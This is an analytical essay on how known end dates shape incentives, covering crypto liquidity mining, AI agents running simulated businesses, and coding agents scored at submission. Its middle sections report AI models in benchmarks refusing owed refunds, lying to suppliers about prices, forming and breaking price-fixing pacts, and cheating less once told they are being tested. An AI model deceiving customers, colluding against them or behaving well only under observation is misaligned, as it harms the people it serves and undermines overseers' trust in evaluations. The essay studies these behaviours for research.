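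Figures on actual use are less dramatic. After Arbitrum's airdrop in March 2023, the number of active addresses stayed about 50% above its earlier level, but transactions per address fell to less than three-quarters of their earlier level, which suggests that total activity ended up only a little higher. Messias and colleagues add that rival networks grew about as much in that period without an airdrop. A 2025 analysis by the data firm DappRadar, reported by The Defiant, found that activity typically settles within weeks at 20–40% above its level before the airdrop. Like Uniswap's 76%, that is a lasting gain only if the project wouldn't have grown anyway.

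### Lock-ups and vesting

Under vesting, a person earns a reward now but receives it later. A lock-up prevents someone from withdrawing a deposit or selling a token before a set date. Uniswap's staff and investors received their UNI over four years, but depositors could sell theirs immediately.

Vesting on its own gives a depositor little reason to stay. Someone who has earned $600 of tokens that will arrive in a year will get them whether or not they leave their deposit in the pool. The delay may put off people who want to sell at once, but depositors have a reason to stay only if withdrawing early cancels the $600, and that reason disappears on the day the tokens arrive. Aave paid its rewards in a form that took seven days to convert into ordinary tokens. This did not keep the money that looped through its pools, but it is weak evidence of what a one-year delay would do.

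*Gasp* (2026) proposes an exchange that pays depositors very little in the first days and over 90% of the full rate within two weeks. Under this design, the depositors in Nansen's data who stayed for one day would have earned almost nothing. The design has no results yet, and depositors who had reached the full rate would still leave if the programme ended.

Locking the deposit itself keeps it in place, but depositors would presumably demand a higher reward for being unable to leave when prices move against them. Locking also makes total value locked harder to interpret, because the figure then includes money that depositors would withdraw if they could.

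A milder option is to spread the same rewards over a longer time. Meta-DAO's *Marinade LM Research* compared eight programmes and concluded that the longer ones kept more of their deposits. Meta-DAO admits that the data are weak. Two of its three multi-year successes, Compound and Balancer, were also still paying rewards, so they can't show what happens when rewards end.

The third, Synthetix, had lost only 1% of its deposits, but Meta-DAO counted them soon after Synthetix's rewards stopped. Aave's retention figure is also high, at 90%, partly because the count starts at the end of the programme, when most of the looped money had already left.

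### Whose figure was misleading

Depositors who left on 17 November did nothing wrong. Uniswap offered to pay them for each block in which their money stayed, and it chose and published the end date. They supplied what it paid for and had not promised to stay longer. They also owed no duty to other investors, unlike a fund manager who pushes up a closing price.

Lying to qualify for rewards is different from leaving when they end. Messias and colleagues describe an operator who used more than 20,000 accounts and a fake exchange to try to qualify for the airdrop of ZKsync, another Ethereum network. The operator was posing as thousands of users, which would be deceptive even if every account had stayed for years.

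When a project pays for deposits through liquidity mining and then presents its total value locked as a sign of popularity, the figure is misleading because it partly reflects the project's own spending. During Uniswap's programme, the four rewarded pairs' share of the exchange's deposits rose from about 30% to 75%, while their share of trading rose only from about 37% to 50%. The Block called total value locked "a vanity metric" and preferred to count users and trading volume. Those measures can also mislead, since one person can open many accounts or trade back and forth between them. Messias and colleagues suggest looking at the fees users pay, because faking activity then costs money unless the project refunds the fees.

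## AI agents running simulated companies for final cash

When Uniswap's rewards ended, depositors could take their money to a rival. A simulated company has nowhere to go after its last day.

In these tests, an AI agent runs a simulated company. Between the agent's decisions, the simulator moves the clock forward, and customers buy or leave, deliveries arrive and bills fall due. The tests last from 30 to 500 days and differ in what they count at the end besides cash. In the two tests with the most detailed records, the late cuts are easy to find, but they are worth little compared with the differences between agents' results.

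### Ten days without restocking

The companies in CEO Arena, the shared market that Yan and colleagues built, buy three products from suppliers and sell them to consumers and businesses. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and some stock, which the score values at $16,000. Its agent revises its plans once a week and can see how many days remain. After 500 days,

score = final cash + liquidation value of stock − $516,000

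Stock here includes goods the company has paid for but not yet received. The mid-priced product costs $48, starts at a price of $75, and counts for $15 if left over.

Near the end of one run, on day 490, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra responded to this formula by setting the reorder target for every product to zero. Over the next ten days the company bought nothing, took in $39,775 from sales and paid $5,840 in costs, at least $4,000 of which was fixed overhead. Its cash rose from $549,476 to $583,411. It finished with 53 unsold units, worth $817 in the score, and a final score of $68,228.

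Setting every target to zero was probably close to the best choice. The most expensive product takes ten days to arrive, so a unit ordered on day 491 would have come on day 501, too late to sell. It would have cost $85 and added $26 to the score, a certain loss of $59. The mid-priced product takes seven days, so a unit ordered on day 491 could still have been sold. Since a sale gains $27 and a leftover unit loses $33, ordering one would have raised the expected score only if the chance of selling it in time was above 55%. Astra also couldn't change its targets again until day 497, and a standing order would have kept buying goods for several days after it was too late for them to arrive in time.

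Yan and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, to illustrate the behaviour, but the averages are consistent with it. Averaged over 24 runs each, Astra finished with stock worth $1,090 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $1,364, down from $16,000 at the start. Some of that drop had nothing to do with the deadline, because an agent that keeps little stock all year will also have little on the last day. In another run, for example, Astra cut its reorder targets on day 7 from 600, 400 and 200 units to 350, 160 and 120 because it had more stock than it needed.

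Astra also did not have to work out the logic of the deadline itself, because the instructions explained it. The run is therefore good evidence that Astra can apply such a rule at the right moment, but weaker evidence that it would look for one unprompted.

### Leaving the stock out of the score

Yan and colleagues checked whether the credit for leftover stock had affected the ranking. They removed it from the 216 company results in their main evaluation and averaged the scores again. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

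| Agent | Official score | Credit for stock | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 1.1 | 115.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 1.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Fixed policy, no language model | −47.3 | 4.0 | −51.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | 9.7 | −124.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | 5.0 | −124.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | 5.4 | −164.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | 15.9 | −330.2 |
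| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | 12.0 | −446.9 |

All nine ranks stayed the same, but the gap between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash shrank from about $5,300 to $600. Counting the leftover stock at its full purchase price would not change the order either. It would add about $36,000 to Claude Sonnet 5's average and about $2,500 to Astra's, far too little for Sonnet to catch up with any model ahead of it.

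Rescoring offers limited reassurance because the agents made their decisions under the official rule, and only the arithmetic changes afterwards. If stock had counted for nothing, agents would have had reason to stop buying earlier and to cut prices in the last week. If it had counted at full purchase price, Astra would have had little reason to stop buying. Yan and colleagues say testing a different rule or horizon would require new runs.

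The fixed policy in the table gives a rough idea of how much winding down stock is worth. It restocks to 150, 100 and 50 units of the three products until the end, regardless of the days remaining. That stock costs $12,950 to buy and counts for $4,000, so ignoring the deadline costs the policy at most about $9,000 on stock. Astra beat it by $164,000 on average, and good timing in the last two weeks can explain only a small part of that lead. The fixed policy still outscored five of the eight language models.

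The deadline could have a bigger effect on decisions made months earlier. The largest research project in the simulation costs $75,000 and takes a median of 150 days, so one that begins after day 350 will probably not finish in time. About 80% of the knowledge it produces would remain after another 500 days, but none of that knowledge counts toward the score. An agent that skips such a project on day 300 may be responding to the deadline just as much as one that stops buying stock on day 490. The skipped project is much harder to spot because it leaves no sudden change in the accounts.

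### A month in which almost nothing was at stake

CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, simulates a software company and uses a simpler score, the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. The researchers ran each model three times and analysed its best run.

| Best run | Final cash | Customers | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | Some until the final week | 1 |
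| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | None from day 420 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | None from around the middle | 1 |

In the run in the first row, Fable 5 forecast on day 469 that its operations spending would fall from $35,000 a week to $7,000. The plan totals $112,000 over the five weeks, $63,000 less than spending $35,000 every week. The difference is half a percent of the final cash. Chen and colleagues show the forecast, but not what Fable 5 then spent.

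The shrinking customer base explains only part of the planned 80% cut to the operations budget. In the forecast's central case, about 85% of customers renew when their monthly bill comes due, so the number of customers would fall by far less than 80%. Most of the cut makes sense only because the simulation was about to stop.

The business was barely making money by then. At the prices and costs in the forecast, an average customer paid about $169 a month and cost about $150 in computing power, which left about $19 to cover support and infrastructure. The company's cash rose from $12,587,222 on day 469 to $12,630,078 at the end, a gain of less than $43,000 in a month. If the agent made the planned cuts, they may have been all that prevented a loss that month.

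So crediting the remaining customers at a realistic price would have changed Fable 5's result very little, because a buyer would not pay much for several thousand subscribers who bring in almost no profit. It would matter far more in a run where the customers were profitable.

The forecast also includes a bolder saving than the cut in support. Customers in this simulation decide whether to stay on the day of their monthly bill, and in one of the five weeks only 325 of roughly 7,000 customers were due to be billed. The plan switches the product to a cheaper AI model for that week and switches back before the next large group decides. At the forecast's own rates, this would save roughly $130,000 in computing costs and lose most of the $52,000 due from the 325. A bank does something similar if it shrinks its balance sheet only on the days when the regulator checks it, though here it is customers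 who judge the product on known dates. The switch doesn't depend on the final deadline, since it would also work in the middle of a run.

A fixed policy did well in this test too. Chen and colleagues tried 24 simple sets of rules with no language model, and the best finished with $15.76 million, more than any agent. Those rules spend $6,000 a day on improving the product for one group of customers and $750 a day on advertising to them, right up to the end, as long as the company has enough cash. Stopping both a month early would have saved about $200,000, a little over 1% of the total. (The developers chose the best of the 24 by running them on the same simulated world that the agents faced, which gives the rules an advantage.)

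### Why two companies lost their customers

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with plenty of cash and no customers, as one would expect from agents that have learned to run a company down for cash before a deadline. Chen and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that Sol "gradually winds the customer base down" and that Opus moves towards "harvesting", which means spending little and collecting what existing customers still pay.

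The timing doesn't fit deadline gaming well, especially for Opus. On day 231 Opus wrote a program to work out which customers were leaving. Of about 16,000 customers whose bills had come due in a recent week, roughly 13,700, or 85%, had cancelled. All 10,613 of the newer customers on the cheapest plan had left. There were still 269 days left, enough for eight or nine more monthly payments from anyone who stayed, so the deadline gave Opus no reason to let profitable customers go.

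Competition could have driven them out. Rival companies in the simulation regularly raise the quality that customers expect, and they copy general improvements to a product faster than improvements aimed at one group of customers. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into targeted improvements, while Opus put in 51%, so rivals could copy more of what Opus paid for. Chen and colleagues also reran the simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and found that the task was generally easier against weaker rivals and much easier with none. These reruns show that competition can ruin a company in this simulation, but not that it ruined these two.

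Another possibility is that the customers weren't worth keeping. If Sol's margins were as thin as Fable 5's on day 469, a small rise in the cost of keeping customers would have made them unprofitable. It could then have made business sense for Sol to stop spending on them whether 80 or 280 days remained, so the deadline would not explain the decision.

The explanations can also apply together. An agent that falls behind its rivals may decide that too few days are left to recover the cost of catching up. With 80 days to go, Sol could have collected only two or three more payments from each customer. The deadline is therefore a more plausible influence on what Sol did in its last few months than on anything Opus did before day 250.

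Chen and colleagues have released the action logs of all their runs, which should help distinguish these explanations. If an agent was harvesting, its spending on development and support should have fallen before cancellations rose, and its notes should mention the days remaining. If competition caused the cancellations, they should have jumped soon after a rival's launch, while spending was still high. The published charts show only the number of customers over time, which would look much the same in either case. Sol's pattern also comes from a single run, since its other two companies went bankrupt at around day 190.

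### Fifty days instead of five hundred

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. None of the models they tried finished with more than its starting $1 million.

An agent that understood the shorter horizon should have invested much less. In Fable 5's best 500-day run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the company spent money on customer acquisition, product development and infrastructure. Cash only later grew to more than $12 million. A company that spent the same amount in a 50-day run would have too little time to earn it back. If no quick profit was available, the best plan was to spend almost nothing and finish close to $1 million.

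The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents invested as if they had more time than they did. But an agent that spent cautiously and still lost a little would also finish below $1 million, and the researchers report the cash balances but not what the agents spent the money on. Rerunning an agent with a different horizon and comparing its decisions as well as its balances is a good way to find out which decisions depend on the deadline.

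### One closing balance sheet under different rules

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson released in 2025, gives an agent a simulated vending-machine business. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold products. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a year and counts only the money in the bank. According to Chen and colleagues, Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average in Vending-Bench 2.

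The change matters in the last few days. Suppose an agent buys a can of drink for $1 wholesale on the last day and fails to sell it. It loses nothing under the first rule but the whole dollar under the second. An agent scored under the second rule should therefore let the machine run empty.

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, give an agent $80,000 and 30 days to run an online shop that buys from suppliers and sells abroad. They count more of the balance sheet than the other tests do:

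final assets = cash + 97% of money held in escrow + 97% of unpaid customer invoices + 85% of stock − supplier bills − loans

Money in escrow is a payment that a third party holds until the sale is complete. The stated reason for not scoring cash alone is that agents could exploit the timing of payments. The discounts exist because a buyer of the whole business would not pay full price for invoices that might go unpaid or stock that might not sell.

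*Factory-simulator* adds unpaid customer invoices at face value and finished goods or materials in the warehouse at a low salvage price. It counts nothing for half-made products or goods in transit. In one of its examples, a small factory makes four monitors for a customer who pays $50 each, one period after delivery. If the factory assembles them one period late, it pays an $8 penalty, and the $200 payment arrives after the simulation has ended. Final cash is $208 lower but profit is only $8 lower, so a score that counted cash and ignored the unpaid invoice would greatly exaggerate the effect of the delay.

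No scoring method has become standard. *Factory-simulator* compares itself with nine other simulated environments for production, supply chains and business, and lists only Vending-Bench as scoring a company's net worth at the end. Most of the others use rewards, costs or measures of factory output, so their results can't be compared directly with a closing balance.

Suppose a trading company reaches its last day with $50,000 in cash and stock that cost $20,000. Customers owe it $10,000, and it owes $25,000 to suppliers and a bank. The table shows the company's score under each rule, before subtracting whatever it started with. The last column shows how much selling all the stock that day for $8,000 would raise or lower the score.

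| Rule | What it counts | Score | Effect of selling the stock for $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Cash, stock at wholesale price | $70,000 | −$12,000 |
| Vending-Bench 2, and CEO-Bench by Chen and colleagues | Cash | $50,000 | +$8,000 |
| CEO Arena, by Yan and colleagues | Cash, stock at about 31% of cost | $56,200 | +$1,800 |
| Business Arena, by Pan and colleagues | Cash, discounted invoices and stock, minus debts | $51,700 | −$9,000 |
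| *Factory-simulator*, with salvage at a third of cost | Cash, invoices, stock | $66,667 | +$1,333 |

The same company is worth anything from $50,000 to $70,000, and the clearance sale is a good idea under three of the rules and a bad one under the other two. (EnterpriseArena, which values a company at five times its last twelve months' revenue plus cash, would give $550,000 if this one had sold $100,000 of goods that year.)

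Only Business Arena subtracts the $25,000 of debt. Leaving debt out is harmless in CEO Arena, where companies pay for everything immediately and can't borrow, but it matters in a simulation with loans, such as EnterpriseArena.

How the score counts unpaid invoices also changes what an agent should do. Suppose a finance firm offers $6,000 today for the $10,000 that customers owe. If the score counts only cash, the agent should accept, even if the best offer is $1. In Business Arena the invoices already count for $9,700, so selling them for $6,000 would lower the score by $3,700. The agent should refuse, as would a real owner who isn't short of cash.

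Counting stock at its full purchase price removes an agent's reason to run it down, but it creates the opposite risk, that the agent can hide a terrible purchase. In one CEO Arena run, an agent running on Doubao Seed 1.8 raised its reorder targets for two products to 10,000 units each on day 105. The company spent $469,372 on stock the next day and went bankrupt on day 110. The stock counted for $151,610, so the company's score was about −$364,000. At purchase price, the same stock would have counted for roughly $490,000, and the company would appear to have lost only about a tenth of its starting value.

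Pan and colleagues' 85% is a compromise between these risks. If the score credits leftover units at 85% of cost, buying another unit of the $48 product that sells for $75 is worthwhile when the chance of selling it in time is above 21%, ignoring storage costs. The threshold is 55% in CEO Arena and 64% under a cash score. An agent under the 85% rule would therefore keep buying closer to the end. But 85% is a guess. It is far too high for goods that nobody wants, and a single discount applies the same rate to them as to goods that would sell the next morning.

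### Which late cuts were reasonable

These companies all stop when the test ends, so the late cuts don't count as gaming. It's still useful to ask whether they would have made sense if the company were opening again the next day.

Astra's decision to stop buying stock would have been a mistake in a company that stayed open. Its company was selling almost $4,000 of goods a day and had 53 units left. New orders take five to ten days to arrive, so a company that reopened on day 501 would have had almost nothing to sell for about a week. At the starting profit margins, it would have lost roughly $7,000 to $14,000, plus the goodwill of customers who found products out of stock. Fable 5's plan for the support budget would also have been a mistake in such a company, apart from the cuts that the shrinking number of customers would justify.

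Other cuts that look like wind-downs would make sense with or without a deadline. On day 231 of one run in CEO Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol moved its company to a smaller plant and wrote in its notes, "Don't keep unused capacity just for terminal value". The move cost $1,000 and saved $130 a day, so it paid for itself about eight days after the smaller plant took over. Rebuilding the capacity would cost $12,000, so an owner with no deadline would also want to downsize unless demand was likely to recover within a few months.

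A shortage of cash can make an agent act as if it were winding down its company. On day 19 of a 30-day run in Business Arena, GPT-5.5 found that its shop had no cash left and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off the slow-moving products and stopped advertising. Those two actions alone might look like a wind-down, but the agent was trying to keep the shop going. It also raised prices that had been too low to be safe and changed its terms so that foreign buyers paid for freight and tariffs.

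The agents' cuts so far did little harm to anyone outside the company, but a cash score can also reward treating customers badly. In CEO-Bench, a customer whose last bill before the end falls on day 471 will bring in almost nothing after that, but serving them for the remaining 29 days costs about $5 a day, or more than $140 in total. An agent maximizing only final cash would do best to take the payment and then provide as little service as it could get away with. Fable 5 doesn't go that far in its forecast, where it plans to restore the better AI model for the last two weeks, when more customers are due to pay. Refusing a refund just before the end would also raise final cash at the customer's expense.

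## Refunds and agreements when the end is near

Refunding a customer for a faulty drink costs a vending machine's owner a few dollars immediately, and the benefits come later, if the customer returns or doesn't leave a bad review. A refund is a small investment, like the repair on day 360, so an agent that cares only about final cash might pay refunds for most of the year and stop near the end. It might also break an agreement with a rival near the end, because such agreements are worth keeping mainly for future business.

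Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business whose current version scores an agent on its money after 365 days. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, quotes Claude Fable 5 deciding whether to pay a customer. The model reasoned that it could "reasonably skip" paying because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon's co-founder, Petersson (2026), identifies the payment in *Vending-Bench* as a refund for a defective item.

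That excuse works as well on day 5 as on day 360. A deadline effect would involve different reasoning, such as that the customer has no time left to come back. Petersson gives no date for the remark and describes Fable 5 only as considering the idea, so it's poor evidence of a late change in behaviour. A single remark also can't show how often the model withheld refunds.

### Refunds refused all year

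An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, deliberated at length over a $3.50 refund that it had promised to a customer called Bonnie but not sent. It considered telling her that the payment was on its way, rejected that as dishonest, and thought of ignoring her. It then decided to pay, because the time spent answering more emails would be worth more than $3.50, but changed its mind again because "every dollar matters". Finally it turned to the next day's delivery and to finding cheaper suppliers so that the business could grow, which suggests that it was not winding down.

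Claude World quotes the model's own review of its year, which lists "Refund Avoidance" as a success that "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". If refunds were typically about $3.50, saving even $200 would have taken about 57 refusals, or roughly one a week. The model therefore seems to have refused refunds for profit throughout the year, not just near the end. The savings probably made little difference to the result, since Inc. puts the model's final balance at about $8,017.

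The figures for Claude Opus 5 support the same conclusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it paid customers $8.54 across six games against other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If Opus 5 had faced similar complaints, paid normally for eleven months and stopped in the twelfth, it would have paid about $600. Unless it received far fewer complaints, it must have refused nearly everything from the start. In one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and processing, and that there was no clear penalty.

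In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 engaged in price-fixing but in none of the deception the company had found in other recent Claude models, which had included lies about refunds. The model evidently thought about the end of the year, because it kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", so an agent can plan for a deadline without obviously cheating anyone.

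However, Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it did so from fear of the consequences, not on ethical grounds. An agent like that has the least to fear on the last day, when no time remains for a penalty to affect it. Its good record over the whole year is reassuring, but the last week would be a harder test.

### Lies to suppliers

Unlike a withheld refund, which is worth most near the end of the year, a made-up quote from a rival supplier is worth most at the start. If the lie brings the price down, the buyer saves on every later order, so the lie is worth nothing on the last day, when no orders remain.

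The dated examples of lying about prices in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) begin early. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the fake quote. At 100 sodas a week, the 35-cent saving comes to about $1,800 over the rest of the year. On day 200 of another run, the model multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and passed the results off as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7, from xAI, lied about a wholesaler's price on day 303, when it still had two months of orders to place.

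Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes honest mistakes. Three chosen examples can't show how lying varied over the year, but they do show that models can lie before the deadline is near. Models can also succeed without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, by Andon's account, and its average of $15,515 was the highest of any model at the time.

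### Customers who do not exist

The tests were simulated, so nobody actually lost $3.50. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar in everyday life, and perhaps an agent that knows it is in a simulation should be judged the same way.

Fable 5's own behaviour doesn't fit that defence very well. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the fraud would have had no real victims either. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone would detect the behaviour, but warns against reading too much into one test.

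In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon's co-founder also replies that people who play a video game know it is a game and behave differently outside it, but it's less clear that models reliably keep the two apart. That is a good reason not to dismiss the results, though the rate of misconduct in a real shop remains unknown.

Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave better. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that customer complaints were test questions. Such an agent might pay a refund just to pass. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a different kind of task and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate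 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and used one environment, but it suggests that a clean record in a recognisable test is weaker evidence of good behaviour for newer models.

Andon Labs has a partial remedy for agents noticing that they are in a simulation. It runs a few real businesses with AI agents, copies one business at a chosen moment along with its agent's history, and continues the copy as a simulation. Petersson reports that agents then show much less sign of noticing, especially in the first few turns. The method would also let researchers test the deadline's effect directly by giving the same agent the same refund request with 300 days left and with three.

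### A price pact that failed at once

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human names (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). They could also send complaints to a "management" address, but management never intervened.

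All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 complained to Sol but declined to report the price cut, and then matched the $2.14. In response, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

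TechRepublic counts 11 truces broken by Opus 5 across all the runs, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 may have had more agreements to break, since it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Sol broke the pact as soon as it was made, but the totals are undated, so they don't show whether any of the breaches came near the end.

It's also debatable whether making a price pact is worse than breaking it. A pact between sellers harms their customers. Breaking it helps those customers, at least until prices rise again, but harms the deceived rival. Opus 4.8 kept at least one such pact and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, which was loyal to its partners but bad for its customers.

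Some models seem more likely to form these pacts than others, though the samples are small. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten.

### What a known last day does to an agreement

Suppose two machines sell the same water, which costs their owners $1.50 a bottle. Each day 100 people buy a bottle from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match. Each owner can keep to an agreed price of $2.15 or cut it to $2.00. The table shows a day's profit.

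| | Rival keeps $2.15 | Rival cuts to $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep $2.15** | You $32.50, rival $32.50 | You $0, rival $50 |
| **You cut to $2.00** | You $50, rival $0 | You $25, rival $25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, you earn more that day by cutting, but you both earn less if you both cut than if you both keep the agreement. In the repeated version, the same two owners face this choice every day, so each can punish the other's cut the next day.

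If both owners know that day 365 is the last, nobody can punish a cut on that day, and both should cut. Since both should cut on day 365 whatever happens on day 364, a cut on day 364 goes unpunished too. The same reasoning carries back to day 1. This is the backward induction of the centipede game, and it implies that two purely selfish owners who trust each other's logic would never keep the agreement.

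A random ending breaks this chain because no day is known to be the last. Suppose there is always a probability *p* of another day, and the rival answers any cut by charging $2.00 from then on. Keeping the agreement brings in an expected 32.5 / (1 − *p*), while cutting brings in 50 + 25*p* / (1 − *p*). Keeping it is at least as good when

*p* ≥ (50 − 32.5) / (50 − 25) = 0.7

So the owners can sustain the agreement if the chance of another day is at least 70%.

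The theory predicts that an agent reasoning backward from day 365 would cheat on day 1, but short-term profit is enough to explain Sol's immediate breach. With two sellers, a one-cent cut to $2.14 would earn $64 on the first day instead of $32.50. If the rival then matched the cut, each would earn $32 a day, and the cheat's first-day gain would take 63 days to disappear. If the rival instead cut its price to $2.00 and kept it there, the gain would be gone in about five days. Whether the breach was profitable depended much more on the rival's reaction than on a deadline months away.

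### People and language models in the same game

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had some students play games with a known number of rounds and others play games of the same average length that could end at random after any round. Players cooperated about 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. In games with exactly four rounds, cooperation began at roughly a third and fell to about a tenth in the last round, close to the one-round level. Players with a random ending still cooperated about a third of the time in round four. Because the average length was the same, the difference is good evidence that knowing when a game will end affects cooperation.

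Cooperation at the start of those four-round games shows that people don't carry backward induction all the way through. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which people played games of four or eight rounds many times with changing partners. Players gradually settled on a plan to cooperate as long as their partner did, up to some chosen round, and then defect. Over successive games, they moved that round earlier. This shift was slow, especially in longer games where cooperation paid well, and people could keep cooperating in the opening rounds even as cooperation declined in the final ones.

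An agent that has run many simulated years with the same last day might likewise learn to break agreements earlier, but an agent that faces the deadline for the first time has had no chance to learn this.

Language models have responded less uniformly in experiments. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with random endings. In the harshest version, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, which makes defection the better choice for a selfish player. Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating. OpenAI's models kept cooperating in the great majority of rounds despite the short expected future, and did badly as a result. These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and because the endings were random, the players could not know in advance which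 round would be the last.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh et al., 2025) reports a drift towards defection at the end of repeated games. This drift could come from the approaching end or from retaliation that builds up round by round. Comparing a model's choices in round ten of a ten-round game with its choices in round ten of a twenty-round game can separate the two, because retaliation has had as long to build up in both games but the end is further away in the second.

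The 14 broken truces in the Arena would allow a rougher check. If they were spread evenly over the year, about one would fall in the last month.

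## Software agents judged on what they submit at the deadline

Companies also use AI agents to write and repair programs. People usually keep using and changing a program after the agent submits it, so a late shortcut can cause problems for them, unlike a wind-down in a simulated company. With software, it's harder to show that the deadline causes the shortcuts, because agents also write poor code when they have plenty of time.

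### From a bug report to a score

A coding agent gets a task description and often a copy of existing code. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits its work or uses up its budget, which may limit time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Automatic tests then check the code in whatever state the agent left it.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. According to Epoch AI, each task comes from a real bug that somebody fixed through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the program. The agent has to fix the same bug, and tests check the result.

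The tests check only what the program does at the deadline, so code that is easy to change later earns no extra credit.

In one task from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), for example, an agent first writes a program that searches Python files. In later rounds, it must add support for two more programming languages, then other features, then another three languages. Suppose the agent can either mix the rules for Python into the search code or keep them in a separate part that is easy to copy. The times below are invented.

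| Design | First version | Two more languages | Three more languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules mixed into the search code | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Rules kept separate | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |

Both versions pass the first round's tests. The separate design takes 30 more minutes to build but saves 25 on each new language, so it saves time overall by the second one. If only the first version is scored, the extra half-hour adds nothing to the score, much like the repair on day 360 or the research that a company cancels to meet its profit target. An agent with a 40-minute limit could finish only the worse design.

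### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted the models' acceptance rates for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

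Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections concern problems that would appear later. The maintainers rejected some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards, which makes it harder to work with. They rejected others because the patch didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Those patches were already faulty when tested, but the tests didn't detect the faults.

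METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which its smaller *Research Update* (2025) had counted as a fault. But it also put them at a disadvantage by giving them only one attempt, since a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

Tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI points out, people often write them to check one specific change. This seems to have had little effect on METR's result. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one of the tasks.

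### Agents that extend their own code

SlopCodeBench measures later problems more directly, because the agent has to build on its own earlier code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 rounds. In each round, the agent gets a new specification and the code from the previous round, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues tried 15 models. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of rounds, and no model got through a whole problem without failing a test. These figures are low partly because old tests stay in force, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. But agents also got worse at each round's main new features, passing the tests for them in 64.6% of first rounds and 35.5% of last rounds.

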